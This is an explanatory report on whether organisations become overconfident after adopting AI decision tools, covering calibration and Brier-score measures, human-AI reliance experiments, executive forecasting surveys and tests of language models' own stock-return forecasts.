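# Do organisations become overconfident after adopting AI decision tools?

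## What does it mean for an organisation to be overconfident, and how is it measured?

An AI decision tool is software that predicts, scores, recommends or drafts an answer to help people or organisations make a decision. Banks use these tools to judge loan applications, hospitals to spot disease, audit firms to pick out odd transactions, and companies to forecast sales. An organisation is overconfident when it acts as if it is right more often than it is. A tool can improve an organisation's decisions and still leave its staff more confident in them than the improvement justifies.

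Predictive tools attach a number or a label to a case. For example, the neural network in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) takes a picture of a white blood cell and returns a probability, say 86%, that the cell is a "blast", an immature cell that points to cancer when there are too many of them. Generative tools write text. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious disease medicine, considers large language models that advise doctors on treatment, such as when a patient with HIV should start antiretroviral drugs. The certainty of a predictive tool is easier to check, because a stated probability can be compared with a record of outcomes. Fluent written advice usually comes without such a figure, and the probabilities that a language model computes internally are for the next fragment of text, not for whether the advice is right.

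### Calibration, discrimination and overprecision

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. About 80% of the judgements that a well-calibrated doctor makes with 80% confidence prove right. If blasts turn up in only 60% of the images that someone rated 80% likely to show them, that person's "80%" means 60% in practice. Overconfidence is having more confidence than one's track record supports.

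Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, such as loans that will default from loans that will not. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad loan gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, explains that 0.5 means no discrimination and 1.0 means perfect discrimination. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool can do well on it and still be badly calibrated. *Prognostic models predicting clinical outcomes in patients diagnosed with visceral leishmaniasis*, a systematic review, gives the extreme case of a model that puts the risk of death at 20% when the true risk is 2%, but may still rank the patients perfectly.

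The blood-cell network also shows, in a working system, that accuracy and calibration are separate. Its original output and a mathematically corrected version were both right on about 94% of images, but the correction reduced the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The corrected version gave probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more, on over four fifths of the images. The original probabilities were less certain than the network's accuracy justified, so poor calibration does not always mean overconfidence.

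When people give ranges instead of single probabilities, overconfidence takes the form of overprecision, which means leaving too little room for error. For example, their 80% ranges might contain the outcome far less than 80% of the time. Overprecision differs from optimism, which makes a sales forecast too high, because an overprecise forecast can be centred on the right figure and still have far too narrow a range.

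### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 90% gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. The technical literature calls them reliability, resolution and uncertainty, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) glosses as calibration error, the discriminative power of the forecasts, and the inherent variability of the outcomes. To compute them, sort the cases into groups by the probability the judge stated. In each group, p is the stated probability, q is the share of cases in which the event happened, and w is the group's share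 of all cases. The overall rate of the event is b. Then:

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score and grows as the event's frequency varies more between groups. The last term, base uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is. It equals the score of a judge who always states the overall rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that it therefore serves as a benchmark that any useful forecast should beat.

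A hypothetical lender has 1,000 loans. Its tool gives half of them a 5% chance of default and the other half a 20% chance, but 10% of the first half and 30% of the second default. Adding the calibration error (0.00625) to the base uncertainty (0.16) and subtracting discrimination (0.01) gives a Brier score of 0.15625. The tool beats the benchmark, so its predictions contain information about borrowers. But a lender that trusted the predicted probabilities would have planned for 125 defaults and had 200.

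The formula is simpler when staff state the same probability p of being right in every case and are right in a share h of cases. With only one group there is no discrimination term, and the score is (p − h)² + h(1 − h). Suppose that before adopting a tool, an organisation's staff state 75% confidence and are right 70% of the time. Afterwards they state 90% and are right 80% of the time.

| | Before the tool | With the tool |
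|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (p) | 75% | 90% |
| Share right (h) | 70% | 80% |
| Overconfidence gap | 5 points | 10 points |
| Calibration error, (p − h)² | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Base uncertainty, h(1 − h) | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.2125 | 0.17 |

The Brier score improves by a fifth even though the overconfidence gap doubles. All of the improvement comes from staff being right more often. The calibration error has quadrupled, and the score would have been 0.16 if staff had said 80% instead of 90%. Accuracy and overconfidence can therefore rise together. Many studies of AI tools report only accuracy or a Brier score that isn't split into its components, so they don't show whether participants became more overconfident.

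In 1,000 decisions before adoption, staff expect 250 mistakes and make 300. With the tool, they expect 100 and make 200. They make fewer mistakes than before, but the gap between expected and actual mistakes grows from 50 to 100, so nobody has planned for half of the mistakes they now make.

### Confidence in what?

Once a tool is in use, we need to distinguish between confidence in people's own judgement, in the tool, and in the decisions people make with the tool. A bank can ask a loan officer how often she would be right without the tool, how often the tool is right, and how often the bank is right when she decides after reading the tool's score. Each answer needs to be checked against a separate record of accuracy.

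People easily confuse these objects. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, traces the confusion to the quality of people's output. Without tools, the quality of a piece of work is a fair guide to its producer's competence. With AI help, a novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence comes from the system. The novice may then judge their own understanding by how the work looks.

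Organisations can also overestimate how accurate a tool and its user will be together. Suppose a tool is wrong on 20 loan files in 100, and a loan officer working alone is right on 70% of files. A manager might expect her to catch 14 of the tool's 20 errors, giving 94 correct decisions. But if she reads the tool's score first and starts from it, she may catch only 4 errors and overrule the tool on 2 files where it was right, leaving 82 correct decisions. A decision to depart from the tool's recommendation, right or wrong, is called an override. The manager's mistake is to treat the officer as an independent check, meaning a review whose errors are not copied from the thing reviewed. The manager can make this mistake even if the officer knows her own limits and the supplier quoted an honest error rate.

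What people believe about a tool is also distinct from what they do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers with experiments on human decisions made with AI advice, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can count. Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring it when it is right. A clerk who doubts a tool but follows its wrong advice for lack of time is over-relying on it without being overconfident.

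Counting reliance properly takes two answers from each person, one before the advice and one after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme of this kind:

| First answer | Tool's advice | Person then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changes the answer | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes the answer | Correct reliance on AI |
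| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Under-reliance |

The scheme cannot classify cases where the person's first answer already agrees with the advice, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. It is also hard to apply to real organisations, such as a hospital or bank, when their records hold only the final decision and not the first answer. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices in experiments. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the joint result of person and tool with that of the person alone, an approach that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls outcome-oriented. This shows whether the combination helps, but a good overall result can hide a fair amount of over-reliance.

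Automation bias is a narrower term that predates modern AI. It means accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission), or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases, each containing one dangerous prescription. The students missed the danger in 49% of cases without alerts and 8% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one instead, they missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. The instructions told them to check every alert against an on-screen drug reference. The results are evidence that trainees over-relied on simple alerts,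 but the study did not report how sure the students were, so the results do not measure calibration.

### Where an organisation's confidence shows

Researchers can ask a person for a probability, but an organisation doesn't give them one, so they have to infer its certainty from what it commits itself to. They can look in at least four places.

Forecast ranges are the most direct measure, because the range a company gives investors for its earnings can later be checked against its accounts. Loss reserves, the money a bank or insurer sets aside for losses it expects, can be checked in a similar way. The invented lender above was overconfident because it reserved for 125 defaults and had 200, a shortfall of 75. A signed opinion, such as an auditor's statement that a company's accounts are sound, is a claim that later corrections may overturn. Dropping a check can also be a sign of confidence.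 A clinic that stops having a second doctor read its scans is acting as though the first reading, with or without a tool, no longer needs a second.

Reserves, audit opinions, dropped second readings and forecast ranges are all imperfect measures of what an organisation believes. Reserves depend partly on accounting rules. An auditor's opinion is close to a yes or no, so it can't express 85% confidence. A clinic may drop a second reading because it has run out of radiologists. Managers also have motives for the forecast ranges they publish, such as leaving themselves a cushion. In *Corporate Managers' Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (2023), Call, Hribar and colleagues surveyed 357 managers at listed American companies, most of them in investor relations. About 60% said that their private expectation was above the middle of their company's published range, and under 7% said it was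 below.

The same survey nevertheless comes close to measuring the calibration of organisations. Almost 90% of the managers were at least 70% confident that reported earnings would fall within their company's first published range. Call and colleagues checked the companies' records and found that earnings had fallen within that range 31% of the time. The deliberate cushion may explain some of the misses, since few managers would mind beating the range, but it does not explain why managers who knew about the cushion were so sure that earnings would fall within it.

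### The baseline without AI

The fullest evidence on how well senior managers are calibrated does not concern AI. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) drew on 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, between June 2001 and March 2011. Each respondent forecast the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the coming year. They gave a best guess and an 80% range, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below the low figure and a 1-in-10 chance that it would exceed the high one.

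Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the executives' 80% range only 36.3% of the time. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. Forecasts made at about the same time are affected by the same market surprises, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Ben-David and colleagues accounted for this overlap and estimated a standard error of 7.8 points, so the 36.3% result is still far below 80%.

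A rough decade alone does not explain why the executives' ranges missed so often, because even in the calmest quarters they caught the outcome less than 60% of the time. The executives widened their ranges when markets were turbulent, but by too little, and in those quarters the ranges caught the outcome only 24.1% of the time. Weak arithmetic does not seem to be the cause either. In one survey, researchers asked how many years a dollar that doubles annually needs to reach a million (the answer is 20), and executives who guessed badly gave ranges no narrower than the rest. The executives' best guesses also showed no significant relation to how the market later performed, so they had no visible forecasting skill to justify their certainty.

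These are individuals' forecasts of a stock index, so they are only indirect evidence of how an organisation views its own business. But executives who gave narrower ranges for the market also gave narrower ranges for returns on their own companies' projects. Executives' answers about those projects implied an average volatility of 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for the return on capital of listed companies. Companies with more overprecise finance chiefs also invested more and carried more debt, though Ben-David and colleagues could not show that the overprecision caused the higher investment. Only 5% to 8% of those invited answered each survey, although the researchers found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply.

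### Why the claim needs a comparison

Given that baseline, finding that a company using AI is overconfident is weak evidence that AI made it so, because it may have been just as overconfident without the tool. Showing that AI increased its overconfidence requires at least a measurement from before adoption.

Measuring overconfidence before and after a tool is adopted is often not enough to isolate the tool's effect. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the finance surveys to 2017. The 80% ranges contained the outcome 36.8% of the time up to mid-2011 and 24.0% of the time afterwards. Best guesses averaged about 5.0% a year over the whole period, in line with actual returns of 5.0%, so this was overprecision without optimism. The study did not look at any decision tool. But if a group of companies had installed forecasting software in the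 summer of 2011, a before-and-after comparison would have blamed the software for a drop of nearly 13 points that occurred among finance chiefs in general. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* says that such designs give only a weak estimate of what would have happened anyway, especially with a single measurement on either side.

Following similar organisations without the tool over the same period helps separate the tool's effect from other changes. In the worked example, the overconfidence gap grew from 5 points to 10. If the gap at comparable organisations without the tool grew from 5 to 8, the tool can account for at most about 2 of the 5 extra points. If their gap stayed at 5, the evidence that the tool caused the increase is much stronger. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for British officials, advises evaluators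 to describe the comparison group clearly, because readers cannot otherwise interpret the result.

Organisations that use AI tools are hard to compare with those that don't, because organisations choose whether to buy a tool and the early buyers may already be bolder. Adoption can also change the work. If the software settles the easy cases, staff are left with harder ones, and their accuracy may fall while their confidence stays the same. An organisation can partly address these problems by introducing the tool at different branches in random order, and by planting known mistakes among real cases to see how many its reviewers catch. Without steps like these, a survey in which AI users are more confident than non-users could equally mean that confident people are drawn to AI.

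## Does working with AI change how sure people are of their own judgement?

Experiments can avoid the problem that confident people may be drawn to AI, because researchers decide who works with a tool and what it displays. Most experiments that measure confidence have used members of the public, recruited online for short tasks. In these experiments, working with AI has made some people surer of themselves and others less sure, and some groups have ended up no more overconfident than people working alone.

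### People pick up the AI's level of confidence

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that confidence passes from a tool to its user. In the experiment, 270 American adults guessed whether people in a public dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. Each participant answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 51% to 100%. Without the AI's help, they were right on 64% of questions. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated.

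In the middle round, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the AI could affect these first answers only through what they had seen on earlier questions. Li and colleagues measured how far each person's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4%. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when participants began working with the AI, a small to moderate effect. In the last round, when they no longer had the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations below its starting level. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, so improvement at the task does not explain why they became surer.

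Participants' confidence changed in all three groups, and the AI's role made no significant difference. In one group the AI was an adviser. In another it was a partner, and its answer counted if its confidence was higher than the participant's. The third group only watched the AI decide.

Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, which gave them something other than the AI's confidence to go by. This feedback weakened the effect. Without it, the gap between participants' confidence and the AI's was 0.53 standard deviations below its starting level in the middle round and 0.41 below it in the last. With feedback, the gap fell by 0.32, and by the last round it no longer differed significantly from its starting level.

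Whether moving towards the AI's confidence worsens a person's calibration depends on where they start. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. If one of them was right 64% of the time and her confidence rose from 72% to 78%, her overconfidence would grow from 8 points to 14. Another 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident. Before the AI was introduced, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link disappeared in the later rounds.

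The experiment's main weakness is that every participant worked with the AI, so there is no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed over 120 questions without it. Some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less so, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the AI wasn't simply raising everyone's confidence. But people who give unusually high figures at first often give less extreme ones later anyway.

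The 90 participants who had the AI as an adviser also stated their confidence in a final answer after reading its advice. Their average confidence in these final answers was only 3.0 points from the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. Confidence of around 80% in the final answers may have been reasonable, because they matched the AI's in 88% of cases and the AI was right 80% of the time. That level of confidence was much too high for the answers people reached alone. Working with a good tool can therefore leave someone fairly well calibrated about the joint decision but overconfident about their own judgement.

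### Why a well-calibrated display did not help

If people take on a tool's level of confidence, a suitable display of confidence might teach them to be better calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested this with the blood-cell network and 300 novices. After studying 40 labelled examples, the novices judged the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, and learned the true answer after each judgement. They then judged another 100 cells, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no feedback and no AI, and their chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score.

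Three groups of 100 people saw answers from the same network. One group saw the network's original, cautious probabilities, another saw the corrected, more certain ones, and the third saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious display improved the novices' calibration. Among those who used it, calibration error, the first term in the Brier formula, fell from 0.063 in the first round to 0.041 in the unaided test. In the other two groups it started at about the same level and hardly changed. Accuracy started at around 70% and rose by 3 or 4 points in every group, with no clear difference between them, so better cell recognition alone does not explain the cautious group's improved calibration.

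The researchers also fitted a curve relating the novices' stated probabilities to how often the cells really were blasts. Leaving aside a slight general bias, a stated probability of 90% in the cautious group corresponded to an actual rate of about 65% in the first round and about 77% in the final test. These novices were still overconfident by the end, but much less so.

The corrected display did not help because its probabilities were calibrated to the network's accuracy, which was far higher than the novices'. A network that is right 94% of the time has to give probabilities near 0% or 100% on most images, or they would understate its accuracy. To a novice, "98% blast" conveys little more than "blast". Seeing it is similar to being told the right answer. The novices had already been told the answers for 100 cells, and earlier research had found this to be a poor way of teaching calibration.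 Almost half of their first-round answers were already 10% or less, or 90% or more, so they needed to see examples of uncertainty, which the corrected display rarely gave. After the cautious display, fewer than 40% of their answers were that extreme.

The cautious group became less certain about all the cells, with no sign that they had learned which ones deserved more doubt. This fits the result from Li and colleagues, in which people also moved towards the AI's average confidence. Here, though, the corrected display did not make novices noticeably more overconfident, perhaps because their confidence was so extreme to begin with.

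Participants did one task in one session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasts. The result also doesn't mean that organisations should make their tools look less certain. The researchers cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's probabilities had been moved closer to 0% or 100%, because they trusted it more. A display that is good for training staff may therefore be worse for the decisions they make while using it. The researchers also argue that users should still be able to see the tool's true probabilities, and that any softened version should be clearly labelled.

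### Better scores with the same overestimate

In other experiments, people estimate their total score after working with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the first study, 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. In an earlier study, 3,543 people without AI got an average of 9.5 right.

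This looks like evidence that AI inflates people's view of their own performance. Statistical modelling in the first study estimated the bias to be about twice as large as in the earlier group. The second study, however, had its own comparison group that worked without AI. Its participants could also earn extra money by estimating their scores accurately.

| Second study | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
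|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The two groups overestimated their scores by almost exactly the same amount. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates about equally, so it didn't reduce the overconfidence they already had. Koch describes the gap between estimates and scores as widening with AI, but the second study doesn't support that, and its comparison is better because both groups took part under the same conditions.

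Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer on a scale from "unsure" to "certain". With ChatGPT, their average rating was 86 out of 100 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones. Without it, the averages were 78 and 73. Confidence was therefore 8 to 10 points higher with AI, while the share of problems solved was 18 percentage points higher. Participants did not rate their confidence as a probability, so the ratings can't be turned into a calibration score. But they show that people with AI had little sense of which answers were wrong. The AUC for using the ratings to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

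Participants may have overestimated their scores partly because they overrated ChatGPT. Those in the first study thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, but it averaged 13.65. Of these participants, 59% described using it in ways that Fernandes and colleagues classed as showing a high level of trust, such as pasting in the question and accepting the answer. In both studies, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2).

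AI changed who was overconfident. Without it, weak performers overestimated their scores much more than strong performers did, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT the difference was smaller, and the researchers no longer found the effect in their model. One likely reason is that ChatGPT brought most people's scores close to its own, leaving less difference in performance to misjudge. Once everyone uses the same assistant, a manager would be less able to assume that the weakest staff are the most overconfident.

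*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no evidence that working with AI inflated people's confidence. In the study, 704 people in five groups predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. Every group did better than it had predicted. People without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 of a question and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, but the differences between groups could easily have been due to chance.

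These tools gave mostly decent help, but the outcome can be much worse when the advice is bad. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at French and Italian universities. Access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and paying participants for accuracy barely helped. With accuracy that low, much of the advice people accepted must have been wrong, so the results are weak evidence about tools that are usually right. They do show that access to bad advice can widen the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3 points, which is nearly calibrated, to 67 points.

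### When AI advice lowers confidence

AI can also make people less sure of themselves. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate they believed came from an AI and made a final prediction.

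The researchers set this estimate above or below each participant's own prediction so that it always disagreed. People were less confident after seeing it, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. Someone could therefore keep their answer but be less sure of it. An organisation that looked only at overrides would miss this doubt, because an override would look like a sign of confidence.

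This result contradicts the idea that AI advice always makes people surer. But the study had no comparison group without advice, so people might have become less confident simply from being asked to think again. The estimate was also unrelated to the conversation, so it gave participants no real reason to doubt themselves, though they couldn't have known that. Lower confidence would improve calibration for people who were overconfident at the start and worsen it for others.

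The experiment is easier to reconcile with the one by Li and colleagues if cases where the person and the tool agree are separated from those where they disagree. Suppose a person is right on 64% of yes-or-no questions and a tool on 80%, as in the income task. If their errors were unrelated, an answer they agreed on would be right 88% of the time. When they disagreed, the person's own answer would be right only 31% of the time. A well-calibrated person should therefore become surer of their answer after agreement and far less sure after disagreement.

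People can become overconfident when they treat an AI tool's agreement as an independent check. Participants in the income task gave the same first answer as the AI about 69% of the time, compared with the 58% expected if their errors were unrelated. They and the AI were probably relying on the same clues, such as education and occupation, and sometimes making the same mistakes. With that much overlap, a shared answer would be right about 82% of the time, but someone who assumed the errors were unrelated would put it at 88%. Because a good tool agrees with its users more often than not, this overconfidence could build up in everyday use, even if each disagreement reduces confidence.

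AI can lead to underconfidence in ways other than disagreeing with people. In Cheatle and Banks (2026), *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, participants made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among those with no support. Support with judgement alone led to overconfidence, but support with both judgement and memory led to underconfidence. Perhaps people who have handed over most of the work no longer feel that the result is theirs, whereas those who still do part of it take credit for the whole. If so, giving a tool more of the task would not steadily increase overconfidence, and could reverse it.

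### People who know their own ability gain more from AI

Calibration also affects how much people benefit from AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Each person rated 160 photographs. 493 people, chosen at random, saw an AI's probability estimate for half of the photographs, and the rest never saw it. The AI did better than about 94% of the people who worked alone.

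In a study by Caplin and colleagues, people judged photographs correctly 65.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points. The benefit was larger for people who knew how good they were. The researchers measured this calibration without AI, as the difference between each person's average confidence and accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained a further 1.4 points, a fifth of the average benefit. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

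People's confidence in their own judgement affected when they deferred to the AI. About four fifths of participants working alone were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 points above average accuracy. More confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, because they stuck to their own view, while less confident people lost more where it was wrong. Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants did worse than if they had copied it every time.

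So people who are overconfident in their own judgement can rely too little on a tool. Koch cites a similar finding by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, whose 249 participants tended to discount good AI advice if they overrated their own competence. The usual worry about AI is almost the opposite, that people trust it too much to check it. A firm could have both problems at once, among different staff.

Caplin and colleagues did not randomly assign people to be well or badly calibrated, so another trait might explain part of the difference, although the difference remained after they accounted for scores on a reasoning test. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) is closer to a direct test because it tried to calibrate some participants' confidence in themselves. Those participants didn't agree with the AI or switch to its answer more often overall, but when they and the AI disagreed, they more often sided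 with whichever was more confident.

### What decides the direction

The most important factor is the gap between the confidence a tool displays and its user's own accuracy. A tool that displays 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is well calibrated, but a user who is right 70% of the time would be overconfident if they matched it. Because tools keep improving, this gap will tend to grow for anyone whose unaided skill stays the same. It matters most when people still have to make some decisions alone, for example on cases the tool can't handle.

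Feedback weakened the drift towards the AI's confidence in the income task, but the blood-cell novices were still badly overconfident after 100 rounds of it. The way help arrives may matter too. *Harder Than You Think*, a set of eight experiments with 2,440 people on outside assistance in general, found that people judged their own ability better when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to use it. An assistant that completes a sentence or fills in a score before anyone asks gives people neither the delay nor the choice.

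Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence as an Emerging Social Referent*, showed people jokes, stories, poems and pictures. Those who believed an AI had made the work became more confident in their own creative ability than those who believed a person had. They seem to have felt they could do better than the AI. A copywriter might therefore gain confidence from a tool because she thinks little of it, while a credit analyst might gain confidence from one he admires.

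### From individuals to organisations

These results may not apply directly to a bank or a hospital. Most participants were novices who used an unfamiliar tool for about an hour or less and had little at stake. Experienced staff can draw on a longer record of their own successes and failures, and clinicians and executives may not respond as the public does. But feedback is usually far slower in an organisation than in an experiment. A participant guessing incomes can learn the answer within seconds, while a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. In that respect, many workplaces are more like the experiments without feedback, where the AI's influence lasted longest.

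An organisation can also become overconfident when its individual reviewers are not. Suppose three reviewers are each right on 80% of cases and report 80% confidence. If their errors are unrelated and all three agree, they are right more than 98% of the time, so their manager can safely treat a unanimous decision as close to certain. If all three instead follow the same tool, which is also right 80% of the time, they will always agree but still be wrong in one case out of five. A manager who continues to treat their agreement as 98% reliable is then overconfident by 18 points. Experiments that test people one at a time cannot detect this, because each reviewer's confidence still matches their accuracy.

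An organisation can also avoid overconfidence when its staff are overconfident, because it doesn't have to act on how sure they feel. For example, a lender whose loan officers have all become too confident can still set aside the right amount for bad loans if it bases the figure on its record of defaults rather than the officers' impressions.

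## What happens to business forecasts once AI is introduced?

Business forecasts are closer to an organisation's real decisions than guesses about strangers' incomes, and they can eventually be checked against what happened. A company that expects high sales hires staff and orders stock, and a brokerage that expects high earnings may tell its clients to buy. Researchers have compared forecasts made with and without AI, and have also tested forecasts made by AI models alone. Most of these studies measure accuracy, but only some record how sure the forecaster was.

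### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

*Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the stock in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

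The two groups started with similar expectations, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), a news report on the experiment. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion group's proved more accurate.

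The researchers measured confidence by whether executives included decimals in their price forecasts. Someone who predicts $131.40 seems to be claiming more precision than someone who predicts $130. Executives used decimals more often after using ChatGPT and less often after talking to peers. This is a weak measure, because a person could copy a decimal from ChatGPT's answer without feeling more confident in the forecast. It also can't show how well calibrated the executives were, because measuring calibration requires a range or a probability to compare with results.

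The accuracy result depends on one stock over one month. If Nvidia's shares had done better, the higher forecasts might have been more accurate. Çelebi reports that ChatGPT had no live market data, but doesn't give its version or the date of the forecasts. Current assistants can usually look up recent prices and news, so they might give different advice.

The experiment also had no group of people who reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it's unclear how much of the $7.31 difference between the two groups' changes came from ChatGPT. If people reconsidering alone would have raised their forecasts by $2, then ChatGPT would have added $3.11 and discussion would have taken off $4.20, so discussion would have had the larger effect. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of replacing a meeting with a chatbot, and it provides little evidence about firms that add a chatbot and keep the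 meeting.

### AI models' own forecasts

One explanation for the executives' optimism is that ChatGPT extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o extrapolated in this way. They used 1,283 past contests in which members of the public had ranked ten stocks by how well they would do the following week, and had GPT-4o rank the same stocks. The model was given 12 weeks of returns for each stock, without company names. It relied heavily on the most recent week and ranked recent winners highest. But stocks that had just risen tended to do slightly worse the next week, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher tended to perform worse. The model still reported an average confidence of 73% in its rankings, and adjusting for its stated confidence did not make the forecasts more accurate.

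A second test measured calibration. Chen and colleagues took 500 cases, each one stock in one month between 1926 and 2023, and gave GPT-4o up to ten years of the stock's earlier monthly returns. They asked for an expected return and an 80% range, in wording similar to Ben-David and colleagues' surveys of finance chiefs. GPT-4o's return forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns it was given and 1.12% for the returns that followed.

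GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time. Of the actual returns, 19% were above the range and 11% below it, compared with 10% on each side for a calibrated forecaster. GPT-4o was too optimistic on average, but it still underestimated how often a stock rises sharply. A simple rule that set each range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the stock's past returns would have done better, containing the actual return 78% of the time.

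The finance chiefs' own 80% ranges had contained the outcome only 36.3% of the time. Their task was different, as they forecast a whole market over a year and were not given a table of past returns. But the contrast suggests that an overconfident tool can still improve the calibration of someone who adopts its ranges, if that person was more overconfident than the tool.

Instructions only partly reduced the model's biases. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and to avoid known biases. The most effective change was to have it reflect on a well-known paper about investors who expect trends to continue, and then rewrite its own instructions. This reduced the trend-following by roughly 30%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, notes that the models show these biases despite demonstrable knowledge of the research on them. The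 format of the data also affected GPT-4o's forecasts, which were more pessimistic when it was given charts of prices than when it was given charts of returns.

Newer models are better calibrated, but they were still overconfident in tests from earlier this year. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to look up information and give 90% ranges for numerical questions. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, so they missed about twice as often as they should have. The figure was 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and only 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than their predecessors, so the shortfall may have shrunk since.

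Forecast ranges that are too narrow can still help tell safe forecasts from risky ones. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compared models' forecasts with the results economists had reported and found that wider ranges generally went with larger errors. A company could therefore use a model's ranges to decide which forecasts need more scrutiny, even if it had to widen every range before relying on it.

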